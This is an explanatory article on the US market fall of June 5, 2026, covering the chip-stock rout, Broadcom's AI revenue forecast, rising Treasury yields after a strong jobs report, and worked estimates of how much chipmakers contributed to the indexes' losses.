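# The Nasdaq's 4.2% fall and the chip-stock rout of June 5, 2026

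## Chip stocks, inflation and the Federal Reserve before June 5

The Nasdaq composite, a share index weighted mostly toward technology companies, fell 4.2% on Friday, June 5, 2026. The broader S&P 500 fell 2.6% in the US market's worst day since October, according to the Associated Press (AP) report *Markets have worst day since October as tech stocks lead the way* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). The main index of computer-chip shares lost 10.3%, its deepest one-day loss since the pandemic panic of March 2020, according to the Reuters text in Tuoi Tre News' *Chip slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026). The chip designer Broadcom had disappointed investors with its forecast on the evening of June 3, and a strong jobs report on Friday morning raised fears of higher interest rates. The market had climbed very fast for two months before this news.

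### The indexes and the AI trade

A share index is a weighted average of many share prices. The S&P 500 covers about 500 of the largest US companies and weights each by its market value, the total price of its shares. A 1% move in Nvidia, the most valuable chipmaker, therefore shifts the index far more than a 1% move in a supermarket chain. The Nasdaq composite is weighted in the same way and covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where most of the big American technology companies trade. The Nasdaq-100 is a separate index of the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies. The older Dow Jones Industrial Average has only 30 members, and technology companies make up less of it.

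The chip index is the PHLX Semiconductor Index, or SOX, which tracks 30 large US-listed companies that design, make or sell semiconductors. According to Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor*, the index began on December 1, 1993, and uses a "modified" weighting by market value. Because it includes only chip companies, gains in other industries, such as banking or drugmaking, can't offset its losses when chip stocks fall.

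The "AI trade" means buying shares of companies that investors expect to profit from AI, above all makers of chips, memory and data-center equipment. The money these suppliers earn from AI comes mostly from the hyperscalers, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that run very large data centers. Memory makers did especially well because, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026), AI had "supercharged" demand for the chips that hold data while processors work on it and for those that store it afterwards.

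Alphabet's plan to sell new shares hurt its stock on June 2, because investors worried about its capital spending and about dilution, the shrinking of each existing share's claim on profits. The same plan was good news for suppliers. Coherent and Lumentum, which make optical parts for data centers, gained 18% and 14%, and the chip index rose 5.9%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

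### The rally from March 30

The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February 28, and the fighting had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for Persian Gulf oil exports. By March 30 the S&P 500 was more than 9% below the record it had set early in the year. The next day it rose 2.9% on hopes of peace, from 6,343.72 to 6,528.52, its largest one-day gain since the previous May, according to AP figures in WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/31/2026* (2026).

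Technology shares had fallen for reasons besides the war. The Nasdaq composite lost 7.1% in the first quarter, compared with 4.6% for the S&P 500. Two months before Broadcom's report, The Standard's *Wall Street soars as traders bet on potential war off ramp* (2026) attributed many of the sector's losses to worries that the hyperscalers were taking too long to show results from their AI spending.

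A truce in early April turned the one-day jump into a rally. The S&P 500 had returned to its prewar level by April 13 (AM 920 The Answer, *US stocks rally and return to where they were*, 2026), and two days later it closed at a record 7,022 (NTD, *S&P 500 Hits Record High as US Stocks Recover*, 2026). It finished at 7,580.06 on Friday, May 29, after a ninth straight weekly gain, the longest such run since 2023 (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 5/29/2026*, 2026). The streak had begun in the week of the March low, and by May 29 the index had risen 19.5% from its March 30 close. Dell, which builds servers for AI, rose 32.8% on May 29 alone after reporting profits far above expectations.

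Chip shares rose much more. The chip index hit a low of 7,084 on March 30, within about a point of where it had ended 2025. By June 3 it had nearly doubled to a peak of 13,998, so its entire gain for the year came in a little over nine weeks.

Some of its members did even better. Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, and Marvell, which designs chips for data centers, both more than tripled in price in 2026 (Choe, 2026, *Wall Street holds steadier as AI stocks recover*, AP). Part of Marvell's gain came from a remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told an audience in Taipei that Marvell might be the next company to reach a value of a trillion dollars. Marvell's shares rose 32.5% on June 2, their best day since they began trading in 2000. Critics took the jump as a sign that AI shares were rising too fast. That is hard to dispute, because Huang had offered praise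 rather than an order for chips, and Nvidia had a stake in the matter, having invested $2 billion in Marvell in March.

### How much the chip index had gained

Reports of the chip index's rise in 2026 differ. Choe gave a gain of "nearly 85%" through Thursday, June 4, while Reuters reported a gain of 73% after Friday's fall. The two figures cannot both describe the same index, because Friday's 10.3% loss would have reduced an 85% gain to 66%.

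The data service behind Barchart's *PHLX Semiconductor Index ($SOX)* recorded a June 5 close of 12,220.76, up 5,137.63 points since December 31. The index therefore started the year at 7,083.13, and its gain after the fall was 72.5%, as Reuters reported. Reversing Friday's 10.26% loss gives a Thursday close of about 13,618, up 92% for the year.

Nasdaq also publishes a version of the PHLX Semiconductor index that doubles each day's percentage move. That version fell 4.3% on June 4, according to FRED's *PHLX Semiconductor 2.0x Daily Leveraged (NASDAQSOX2DL)*, a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The ordinary index therefore fell about 2.2% that day, so it must have closed near 13,918 on Wednesday, June 3. Halving the leveraged version's fall on June 5 gives 10.3%, which matches the reported loss.

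| 2026 | Chip index | Gain since December 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| March 30 (low during the day) | 7,084 | 0% |
| May 29 (close) | 12,829 | 81% |
| June 3 (close, derived) | about 13,918 | about 96% |
| June 4 (close, derived) | about 13,618 | 92% |
| June 5 (close) | 12,221 | 73% |

The AP's lower figure may come from a different index, since Choe referred only to "a widely followed index of semiconductor stocks". It may also have been taken at Friday's open, when the chip index was at about 13,060, 84% above its level at the end of 2025. Either way, 92% is the better number for the day before the rout. Even after its worst day in six years, the index had only fallen back to its level in the second half of May.

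### A narrow and expensive market

Most shares took little part in the rally. According to the investment firm Man Group, the S&P 500 returned more than 11% in 2026 through the end of May, but only 2.4% without its AI-related stocks. (Man Group's 11% figure presumably includes dividends, since the index rose slightly less than that.) AI-related companies therefore supplied more than three-quarters of the gain. In May, only a quarter of the stocks in the index outperformed it.

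The same split appeared in markets abroad and within the technology industry. In a note relayed by TMGM's *Equities* (2026) on June 2, Danske Bank's analysts estimated that global shares had risen about 17% since March and technology shares roughly 45%, and described the latest day's advance as "extremely narrow". On June 3, chip shares were at new highs while an index of software shares was near its lowest level in years, according to Schwab Network's *U.S. Economy*.

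The S&P 500 weights companies by market value, so the few very large companies that lift the index can also pull it down while most other shares hold steady. An investor in a plain S&P 500 fund therefore owns more of the AI trade than they might expect from a fund of 500 companies.

The market was also expensive, though how expensive depends on which profit estimates one trusts. The S&P 500 traded at about 21 times expected earnings, so investors paid $21 for each dollar of annual profit that analysts forecast. That profit equaled about 4.8% of the price, while a ten-year US government bond yielded about 4.5% with almost no risk of default. The comparison is rough because profits can grow and the bond's interest payments are fixed, but it shows how much of the price depended on growth.

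Companies had been delivering growth. Choe acknowledged that chip and memory makers were "reaping big growth in revenue and profit", and Danske expected AI earnings to grow far faster than the economy. But a multiple of 21 is only as sound as the profit forecasts behind it, and much of the strength in those forecasts came from the same few AI suppliers. Disappointing results from them would reduce both expected profits and the price investors would pay for each dollar of those profits. Few investors had prepared for this. They were buying few put options, which pay off when prices fall, relative to call options, which pay off when prices rise.

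### Oil, inflation and Treasury yields

The economy was in worse shape during this boom than share prices implied. Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, cost about $70 a barrel before the war and settled at $118.35 on March 31, its highest close since June 2022 (Fortune, 2026). News of the April truce then cut the price by 14% in a day, to roughly $94 (Fortune, 2026). On June 5 Brent settled at $93.09, less than a dollar below that level, with the strait still essentially blocked and a tentative deal to extend the ceasefire not yet final. Cheaper oil can therefore hardly account for the share gains of late April and May.

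Higher oil prices raise the cost of fuel and of transporting goods, which pushes up other prices. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, prefers to measure inflation with the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which tracks what households buy. The index rose 3.8% in the year to April, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, April 2026* (2026). That was the fastest rise since 2023, according to Treasury & Risk's *US consumer spending under pressure as inflation picks up* (2026), and nearly twice the Fed's 2% target. Oil explains only part of the increase. Excluding food and energy, the index rose 3.3%, and tariffs were already pushing prices up before the war began. Household incomes after tax and inflation fell 0.5% in April, and households saved only 2.6% of their after-tax income.

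Inflation affects share prices partly through the bond market. A Treasury yield is the annual return on US government debt at its current price, and it rises when the price falls. If a government note will pay $104 in a year, a buyer at $100 earns 4%, while a buyer at $99 earns about 5%. Traders measure changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a move from 4.50% to 4.54% is four basis points. The yield on two-year notes mostly follows expectations about the Fed's short-term rate. The ten-year yield influences mortgages and other long-term loans, and investors use it to judge what shares ought to return.

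In March alone, the two-year Treasury yield climbed 42 basis points to 3.80% and the ten-year yield climbed 35 basis points to 4.31%, according to *Stock Market Update* (2026). Just before the jobs report on June 5, they stood at 4.04% and 4.50%. Investors in government debt had therefore kept demanding higher returns throughout the spring rally, even though good news about the war might have brought yields down. Shareholders had so far been able to disregard the higher yields because profits were growing so quickly.

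### Kevin Warsh's arrival at the Federal Reserve

An oil shock raises prices, which gives a central bank reason to raise interest rates, but it also slows the economy, which gives it reason to cut them. The Fed held its policy rate steady through the spring, but by early June some of its officials were talking about raising it. On June 2 one of them, Beth Hammack, spoke of possible rate rises, and the government reported 7.6 million job openings. FXEmpire's *US stocks climb to records as chip rally powers stock market* described the two together as the main risk to the market, though it still recommended buying.

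The Fed also had a new chairman, Kevin Warsh, who had been a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011. President Donald Trump had spent months criticizing Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, for being reluctant to cut rates, according to The Journal's *Warsh is sworn in as the Fed chair* (2026). Trump nominated Warsh in March. The Senate confirmed him on May 13 by 54 votes to 45, according to Quartz (2026), and he took office on May 22. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the policy rate, unanimously chose him to lead it the same day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh takes oath of office as chairman* (2026). Powell kept his seat on the board, which no departing chairman had done in almost eight decades.

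Trump told Warsh at the ceremony to be "totally independent" but also said he would like Warsh's help in stimulating the economy. Inflation was at 3.8%, and investors had no record of Warsh as chairman from which to judge how he would balance these two wishes. Most expected no change in rates at his first policy meeting, set for June 16 and 17, but were uncertain about the rest of the year.

Investors showed little general alarm on Thursday, June 4, the last session before the rout. The chip index slipped from its record after Broadcom's results, and Capelouto (2026), in *Chip stocks fall after extended rally*, reported "fresh doubts" about how long the AI spending boom could last. But healthcare and financial shares led the Dow up 1.7% to a record close on hopes of peace with Iran, while the S&P 500 gained 0.4% and the Nasdaq composite lost 0.1%, according to CommBank's *Wall Street ends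 mixed as chip sell-off weighs on Nasdaq* (2026). The Labor Department was due to publish its count of May jobs the next morning.

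## What fell on June 5, and how chipmakers pulled down the indexes

### From the jobs release to the close

Chip stocks were already falling when the May jobs report came out. In premarket trading on Friday, Nvidia was down 1.2%, while Intel, Micron, Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) were down between 1.2% and 2.5%, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq, S&P futures decline as semiconductors slip; payrolls in focus* (2026). At 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, the Labor Department reported 172,000 new jobs for May, roughly double the forecasts, and Treasury yields jumped. By 9:17, index futures, which trade before the stock market opens, implied a fall of about 0.6% in the S&P 500 and 1.4% in the Nasdaq-100, based on the point changes in Briefing.com's *Futures point to lower open, S&P weekly win streak at stake* (2026).

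At the 9:30 open, the S&P 500 was down 0.6% and the Nasdaq composite 1.1%, while the Dow was slightly up, according to Singh (2026) in *S&P 500, Nasdaq slip at open after solid jobs data*. The chip index fell much further, opening at about 13,060, 4% below Thursday's close. Half an hour later, the Nasdaq composite was down 1.8% and Nvidia 3.1%, according to Chan and Ott (2026).

Thursday had begun similarly, with the chip index falling nearly 6% after Broadcom's results, but buyers stepped in and it finished only 2.2% lower, according to Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026). On Friday the index was down 5.8% at 11:25 a.m., according to *Semiconductor weakness and rising yields weigh on market* (2026), so an investor who had profited from buying Thursday's dip might well have tried again. This time the index kept falling. It was down 7.8% at 1:10 p.m., according to *Rising yields add pressure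 to ongoing semiconductor retreat* (2026), and closed 10.3% lower.

The wider market fell with it, and the decline sped up late in the day. The Nasdaq composite was down 2.6% shortly after noon, according to the Associated Press' *Stocks slump as big tech sinks and a strong May jobs report*, and 3.1% in Reuters' *Wall Street slumps as chips slide, robust jobs data stokes fears* (2026), published at 2:40. By 3:18 the Nasdaq was down 4.4% and the Dow was down 773 points, according to the Associated Press. Both recovered a little before the close at 4:00. Investors traded 22.9 billion shares on US exchanges, about 13% more than the average of the previous 20 sessions, which is busy but not extraordinary for a fall of this size.

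| Index | Change | Change in points | Close on June 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −1.35% | −695.15 | 50,866.78 |
| S&P 500 | −2.64% | −200.57 | 7,383.74 |
| Russell 2000 (smaller companies) | −3.47% | −101.83 | 2,833.50 |
| Nasdaq composite | −4.18% | −1,121.53 | 25,709.43 |
| Nasdaq-100 | −4.77% | −1,450.21 | 28,957.60 |
| Chip index | −10.26% | −1,396.74 | 12,220.76 |

The closes for the Dow, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq composite come from *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips stocks slide* (Culp and Singh, 2026), and those for the Nasdaq-100 and the chip index come from the market-data site NiftyTrader. All six indexes were still up for the year. The Russell 2000 fell more than the S&P 500 that day but was still up 14.2% since December, according to *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 6/5/2026* (Associated Press, 2026). The fall also ended the S&P 500's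 run of nine weekly gains, because the index had been up only 0.1% for the week on Friday morning.

### How rare a day it was

The day's fall was rarer for indexes that depended more heavily on chips. The S&P 500 had last fallen this much on October 10, 2025, when the Trump administration threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, Troise and Veiga reported. The Nasdaq composite's last comparable fall was in April 2025, during the rout that followed President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs, and the chip index's was in March 2020.

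The selloff deepened during the afternoon. Just after noon, the S&P 500 was heading for its biggest fall since March. In the 2:40 report, the Nasdaq composite's loss was its largest since October 10, and the chip index's 8.1% loss was its steepest since the tariff rout. By the close, the Nasdaq composite had fallen more than it did on October 10, and the chip index had fallen more than on any day of the tariff rout.

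June 5 was the worst day of 2026 up to that point for both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq composite, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *S&P 500, Nasdaq Log Worst Trading Day of the Year* (2026). Both had larger one-day losses on November 20, when the Nasdaq composite fell 5.28% and the S&P 500 fell 3.70%, according to Schwab's *November Nightmare on Wall Street*.

Option prices also show how unusual the fall was. The Cboe Volatility Index, or VIX, measures the movement in the S&P 500 implied by option prices over the next 30 days, stated as a yearly percentage. Dividing it by about 16, the square root of the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move. The VIX closed at 15.40 on Thursday, which implies daily moves of about 1%. The S&P 500's 2.64% fall on Friday was around two and a half times that. The VIX rose 40% that day to 21.51, its biggest one-day increase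 since April 2025.

### Which stocks fell, and which rose

Micron lost more than any other stock in the S&P 500. Marvell, which was not yet a member, lost more still.

| Company | Main business | Change on June 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Data-center chips | about −17% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −13.3% |
| Intel | Processors | −11.3% |
| AMD | Processors and AI chips | almost −11% |
| Oracle | Business software and cloud computing | −9.7% |
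| Broadcom | Custom AI chips and networking | −7.9% |
| Tesla | Electric cars | −6.6% |
| Cisco | Networking equipment | about −6.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −6.2% |
| IBM | Software and computing services | about −5.5% |
| Meta | Social media | −5.5% |

Most of these changes are from *Weekly Wrap*. Those for Marvell and AMD are from Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026). Those for Cisco and IBM are provisional closing figures from Trading Economics' *Tech Rout Drags US Stocks Sharply Lower* (2026), which listed both among the Dow's three worst performers.

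Broadcom, whose forecast two days earlier had set off the selling, fell less on Friday than most of the other chipmakers in the table. But it had already dropped 12.6% on Thursday, and its two-day loss was almost 20%. Marvell lost much of what it had gained on Tuesday after Jensen Huang praised the company. The heaviest selling was in some of the year's biggest gainers, including Marvell and Micron.

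Meta's 5.5% decline had a separate cause, a report that it was considering a share sale to pay for AI equipment. Other very large companies that spend heavily on AI did better. The communication services sector, which contains both Meta and Alphabet, fell only 1.7%, so the rest of the sector must have lost less than that on average. Amazon's sector, consumer discretionary, fell 2.4% even with Tesla down 6.6%. Shares of AI equipment suppliers therefore fell more than those of most companies that buy the equipment, though a fund of software shares, including some buyers, also fell 4.2%.

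Five of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose. Consumer staples, the makers and sellers of food, drink and household goods, gained 1.6%, followed by utilities at 0.8%, health care and real estate at 0.7% each, and financials at 0.1%. People buy groceries and electricity even in bad times, so investors often move into such shares when they're nervous. But this buying faded in the afternoon. At 1:10 p.m., staples had been up 2.1% and health care 1.5%. Cooper Companies, which makes contact lenses, was one of the day's better stocks, gaining 8.6% on good quarterly results.

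Gold, bitcoin and government bonds fell along with shares. Investors often buy gold as a refuge, but it pays no interest, so it becomes less attractive when bonds pay more. It was down almost 3% at $4,341.52 an ounce in the early afternoon, after touching its lowest price since March 24, according to Reuters' *Gold falls about 3%*. Bitcoin dropped below $60,000 for the first time since October 2024, according to AFP's *Bitcoin drops below $60,000, first since October 2024* (2026). It was down about 6% at its lowest, around midday in New York, and 4.1% when the stock market closed.

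### One trillion dollars or 1.3 trillion

News reports put the losses at between "more than" $1 trillion and $1.3 trillion. These figures measure the drop in market value, not cash that left the market. Market value is based on the latest share price, so a fall in price reduces the value of every share, including the great majority that nobody sold that day.

The figures differ because they cover different companies. Culp and Singh gave the lower figure for the 30 companies in the chip index. Reuters gave the higher figure for US-traded chipmakers, including some outside the index. The lower figure is also only a minimum, so the two are compatible, and either is usable if identified with the group it covers. Neither covers the whole stock market, which lost more because most other shares also fell.

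Nvidia, Micron and Broadcom together lost some $610 billion in value, nearly half of the $1.3 trillion total. Nvidia lost more than $300 billion and fell below a value of $5 trillion, according to Axios' *Chips sector bloodbath drags Nasdaq down 4.2%*. Micron lost about $150 billion. Broadcom fell 7.92% to a closing value of $1.83 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *After 11% Wipeout, XSD Investors Must Hate Broadcom* (2026), which implies a loss of about $157 billion. Broadcom lost slightly more in dollars than Micron, despite a much smaller percentage fall, because it was worth nearly twice as much. For the same reason, a given percentage fall in a larger company pulls a value-weighted index down more.

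### How much of the S&P 500's fall came from chips

In a value-weighted index, each company's weight is its share of the total market value of all members. The index's return is the sum of every member's weight times its return:

index return = (weight₁ × return₁) + (weight₂ × return₂) + … + (weightₙ × returnₙ)

If a company makes up 5% of an index's total value and its share price falls 10%, the index falls 0.5%, provided nothing else changes. Investors call that half a percentage point the company's contribution. The same arithmetic works for a group of companies, using the group's combined weight and average return.

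Semiconductor companies made up roughly 18% of the S&P 500, according to SpotGamma's *The AI Trade Unwinds* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *Semiconductor Exposure in S&P 500 Hits 18%*, gave the same share in May and put it at more than double the peak of the dot-com bubble. SpotGamma, a firm that analyzes options trading, also reported that SMH, a large exchange-traded fund of chip stocks, fell 9.2% on June 5. Multiplying the two gives

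18% × −9.2% = −1.66 percentage points.

Chipmakers therefore accounted for about 1.7 of the 2.64 percentage points that the S&P 500 lost, or 63% of the fall, although they made up less than a fifth of the index's value.

This is an estimate, because the fund and the S&P 500's chip group don't hold the same companies in the same proportions. The most likely source of error is Nvidia, the most valuable chipmaker, which lost only 6.2%. If it weighs more in the S&P 500's chip group than in the fund, the group fell by less than 9.2%. If the whole group had fallen only 6.2%, it would have contributed 1.1 points, or about 42% of the S&P 500's loss. If it had fallen 10.3%, as the chip index did, it would have contributed about 1.9 points. The true figure is very likely between these two, and even at the low end, the group's share of the loss is more than twice its share of the S&P 500.

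A wider version of the calculation takes in the whole technology sector. The sector made up 39.4% of the S&P 500's value on Monday, June 1, above the peak of nearly 35% in March 2000, according to Reuters' *US tech stocks' market dominance reaches new heights and presents new risks* (2026). It fell 5.8% on Friday, for a contribution of about 2.3 points. Subtracting the chipmakers' estimated part from the sector's, and the sector's from the index's total, leaves a rough division of the day's loss:

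| Part of the S&P 500 | Weight | Average change | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 18% | −9.2% | −1.7 |
| Other technology | 21% | about −3% | −0.6 |
| All other sectors | 61% | about −0.6% | −0.4 |
| Whole index | 100% | −2.64% | −2.6 |

The average changes in the second and third rows are the values needed to make the sum correct, so they absorb any error in the first. The contributions don't add exactly because of rounding. *Weekly Wrap* also gives a smaller fall for the technology sector, 5.3%, which would lower its contribution to 2.1 points and raise that of all other sectors to nearly 0.6. On either figure, technology accounted for at least about four-fifths of the loss, and the other 61% of the index fell by less than 1%.

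The equal-weight version of the S&P 500 provides a check that doesn't rely on such an estimate. It gives each company a weight of about 0.2%, so Nvidia counts no more than a regional utility. The equal-weight index fell 1.5%. The ordinary index lost another 1.1 points because the biggest companies, on the whole, fell more than the smaller ones.

Among chipmakers, by contrast, equal weighting made the loss bigger, because the largest company fell less than most of its smaller rivals. XSD, a fund that holds about 40 chip stocks in nearly equal amounts, lost 11%, more than SMH or the chip index. 24/7 Wall St. used this fund to argue that Broadcom alone cannot explain the day, because Broadcom was not among the fund's ten largest holdings. That seems right arithmetically. A 7.9% fall in one of the fund's smaller positions can't produce an 11% loss, so other chip stocks must have fallen heavily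 too. But the fund's weights don't show whether Broadcom's forecast caused those falls.

### Why the Nasdaq fell more and the Dow less

The Nasdaq composite fell further than the S&P 500 because chipmakers and other technology companies make up more of it, while many of the banks, utilities and food companies that held steady on Friday trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

If chipmakers lost 9.2% and contributed 1.66 percentage points of the S&P 500's loss, the rest of the index fell about 1.2% on average. With those same two returns, an index would need a chip weight of 37%, twice that of the S&P 500, to lose 4.18% as the Nasdaq composite did. The composite's actual chip weight was probably lower, since its other members include many software and small companies that fell by more than 1.2%. The Nasdaq-100 fell further, by 4.77%. It excludes financial companies and the thousands of smaller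 stocks in the composite, so the largest companies carry more weight.

The Dow is the sum of the prices of one share of each of its 30 members, divided by a number that its managers adjust after stock splits and changes of membership. A company's influence on the index therefore depends on its share price, not its total value. On Tuesday, June 2, Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, closed at $909.81 a share and Nvidia at $222.82. At those prices, a 1% move in Caterpillar moved the Dow about four times as much as a 1% move in Nvidia, a far more valuable company.

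Nvidia fell $13.55 a share on Friday and lost more than $300 billion in value. A $13.55 fall in Caterpillar, or about 1.5%, would have had exactly the same effect on the Dow. The Dow's 1.35% loss shows that losses extended beyond chip stocks, but it is nearly useless as a measure of what shareholders lost because company size barely affects it.

### How many stocks fell

Troise and Veiga found almost as many rising stocks as falling ones in the S&P 500. But falling stocks outnumbered rising ones by 3.14 to 1 on the NYSE and by 3.48 to 1 on the Nasdaq exchange, where 3,737 stocks fell and 1,074 rose.

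Both can be true, because these counts give every stock equal weight and cover different companies. The S&P 500 covers only large companies, while on the Nasdaq exchange alone more than 4,800 stocks rose or fell that day. Most of those are small, and the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, fell 3.47%. *Weekly Wrap* attributed that fall to the jump in Treasury yields. If that is correct, the day combined two declines: a concentrated one among large technology companies, which accounts for most of what the S&P 500 lost, and a milder one across thousands of small companies, which the fall in chipmakers can't explain by itself. The second decline also widened late in the day, since the 2:40 report put the ratio of losers to winners at only 2.8 to 1 on the NYSE and 3.07 to 1 on the Nasdaq exchange.

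An even split also fits the 1.5% fall in the equal-weight S&P 500, because the losers fell much further than the winners rose. For example, if half the members had gained 1%, the other half would have had to lose 4%, on average.

Fourteen members of the S&P 500 reached their highest price in a year on June 5, and only three reached their lowest. The chipmakers were still far above their lows. Micron fell $132 that day to close at $864, about three times its price at the start of the year.

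## Broadcom's forecast and doubts about AI spending

About half of Broadcom's revenue comes from AI. It helps large technology companies design processors for their own data centers and then supplies the chips. The best-known example is Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, which Google uses to train and run its Gemini models. Custom chips do a narrower range of work than Nvidia's general-purpose AI chips but can cost their owners less. Broadcom also sells business software and the networking chips that link processors together. The networking chips brought in almost 40% of its AI revenue in the spring quarter.

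Investors treat Broadcom's forecasts as news about AI spending in general because so few customers buy its custom chips. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Hock Tan counted six: Google, Meta, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and two he did not name. These customers order early because they must also secure memory, electricity and buildings, and Tan said he could now see demand into 2028. Broadcom therefore learns of changes in their plans long before they appear in the customers' accounts.

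A weak forecast from Broadcom could mean that its customers are spending less, which would hurt every chipmaker, or that they are spending as much as before but buying more from its rivals.

### The June 3 results

Broadcom (2026) reported record revenue of $22.19 billion for the quarter that ended on May 3, up 48% from a year earlier. AI chips brought in $10.8 billion of that, up 143%. For the next quarter, the company forecast revenue of about $29.4 billion, including $16.0 billion from AI chips, which would be slightly more than three times the AI revenue of a year before.

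On the call, Tan also forecast $56 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2026, up about 180%, and repeated a March forecast of more than $100 billion in fiscal 2027.

| Measure | Broadcom | Analysts' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue | $22.19 billion | $22.27 billion | −0.4% |
| Third-quarter revenue forecast | $29.4 billion | $28.54 billion | +3.0% |
| Third-quarter AI forecast | $16.0 billion | $16.36 billion (Visible Alpha) | −2.2% |
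| Third-quarter AI forecast | $16.0 billion | $17.2 billion (Bloomberg) | −7.0% |
| Fiscal 2026 AI forecast | $56 billion | $57.6 billion (Bloomberg) | −2.8% |

The two revenue averages and the Visible Alpha figure come from Reuters' *Broadcom's sales and AI chip forecast comes in below expectations, shares tumble* (2026). The Bloomberg figures come from Asia Business Daily's *Broadcom Projects $16 Billion in Q3 AI Chip Sales* and from the investment site Oninvest.

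Broadcom's revenue fell only slightly short of expectations, if at all. Futurum's *Broadcom Q2 FY 2026* (2026) used an average estimate of $22.13 billion, which Broadcom beat. The AI forecast was a clearer disappointment, though the size of the shortfall depends heavily on whose average estimate one uses. Total revenue for the third quarter was on course to beat expectations only because of Broadcom's other businesses, such as software, where the company expected revenue to rise from $7.2 billion to $8.9 billion in a single quarter. That growth did little to reassure investors who had bought the shares for AI.

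Broadcom's $56 billion forecast implied that AI revenue would rise in the last quarter of the fiscal year, although Harlan Sur, an analyst at JPMorgan, suggested on the call that it implied a fall. Broadcom had sold about $19 billion of AI chips in the first half, and another $16 billion in the third quarter would bring the total to $35 billion. That would leave $21 billion for the fourth quarter, about a third more than in the third.

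Broadcom's unchanged forecast for 2027 probably hurt the stock most. *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the stock fell slightly after the release, then much further once Tan declined to raise the $100 billion forecast. The financial site Parameter recorded an after-hours loss of 5.6%, and Wheatley later put it at almost 14%.

Tan had not lowered anything. He told Sur that AI revenue in 2027 would exceed $100 billion "very easily" and that he did not want to update the number every quarter. He also told another analyst that Broadcom still planned to ship about 10 gigawatts of chips that year, measured by the power they draw, and that "nothing has changed". (Reuters reported a slight increase in that target, which the transcript does not support.)

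Joshua Buchalter of the investment bank TD Cowen pointed out that these two forecasts were hard to reconcile. Broadcom had previously spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion in revenue per gigawatt, so 10 gigawatts should bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Tan replied that revenue per gigawatt would rise with each generation of chips, which did not explain the gap. The $100 billion may be a cautious minimum, or Broadcom may have been selling less with each gigawatt. On the same call, as the Miami Herald noted, Tan said Broadcom would supply "only chips", after earlier plans to sell complete AI systems. If some analysts still included complete systems in their forecasts, part of the AI shortfall came from this change in what Broadcom sells rather than from weaker demand.

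Demand for Broadcom's AI chips did not appear to be falling. Customers placed more than $30 billion in new orders for them during the quarter, almost three times what the company shipped.

A better reason for doubt is how some of those customers will pay. Broadcom was setting up a financing vehicle with Apollo, Blackstone and other investment firms to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, starting with $35 billion. Tan said it would serve AI developers who "otherwise might have difficulty getting access" to Broadcom's technology. He named Anthropic and OpenAI as the main users. Some of the demand he called "insatiable" therefore depended on outside investors continuing to provide money.

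### What Tan said about Google

Google had signed a long-term agreement with Broadcom in April covering several generations of TPUs. Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis mentioned "a lot of concern" about Broadcom's share of Google's business and asked how firm the agreement was. Tan called Google's commitment "very substantial" in dollars. He said Broadcom would like to win every design, but "we fully expect that there'll be some diversity of sources for them".

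As reported, Tan acknowledged other suppliers, but he did not say that Google would buy less from Broadcom. He linked the extra suppliers to Google's growing need for computing power. The point was not entirely new, since the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek was already working on TPUs, according to Barchart.

During Thursday's session Marvell, a direct rival of Broadcom in custom chips, was down nearly 5%, and AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm were down between 1.6% and 6.5%, according to Reuters' *Broadcom set to shed $300 billion in value* (2026). These competitors should have gained if investors had mainly feared that Broadcom was losing orders to them. The sellers either had doubts about total AI spending or thought that chip shares in general had become too expensive.

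### How threefold growth can lower a share price

A share price already includes the growth that investors expect. Suppose a company earned $1 a share last year and investors expect $4 next year. If they pay 25 times expected profit, the share costs $100. If the company then forecasts $3, its profit would still triple, but at 25 times profit the share would be worth $75. If the lower forecast also makes investors less confident about later years, they may pay only 22 times profit, and the price would drop to $66.

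Broadcom's shares fell more because of a lower price-to-earnings multiple than because of any drop in expected profit. A 2% to 7% shortfall in one quarter's AI sales could not by itself justify Thursday's 12.6% fall, given that forecast total revenue was above expectations. At least 22 analysts raised their price targets after the results. The shares had traded at 29.9 times expected earnings. If those expected earnings had not changed, the multiple would have been about 26 after Thursday's fall and 24 after Friday's.

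Broadcom's shares had also risen 15% in the two weeks before its report, helped by Marvell's strong results. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, said the company's high expectations had met "a market that wanted perfection". The 15% gain implies a price of about $417 two weeks earlier, and the shares closed at $418.91 on Thursday. Thursday's selling therefore erased roughly what the shares had gained in anticipation of good news.

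### Broadcom's two-day loss and its loss for the week

Broadcom lost almost 20% in two days but only about 13% to 14% over the week, because the shares had risen before the results came out.

| 2026 | Broadcom share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week of June 1 | about $447 | |
| Wednesday, June 3 | $479.23 | about +7% |
| Thursday, June 4 | $418.91 | −12.6% |
| Friday, June 5 | about $386 | −7.9% |

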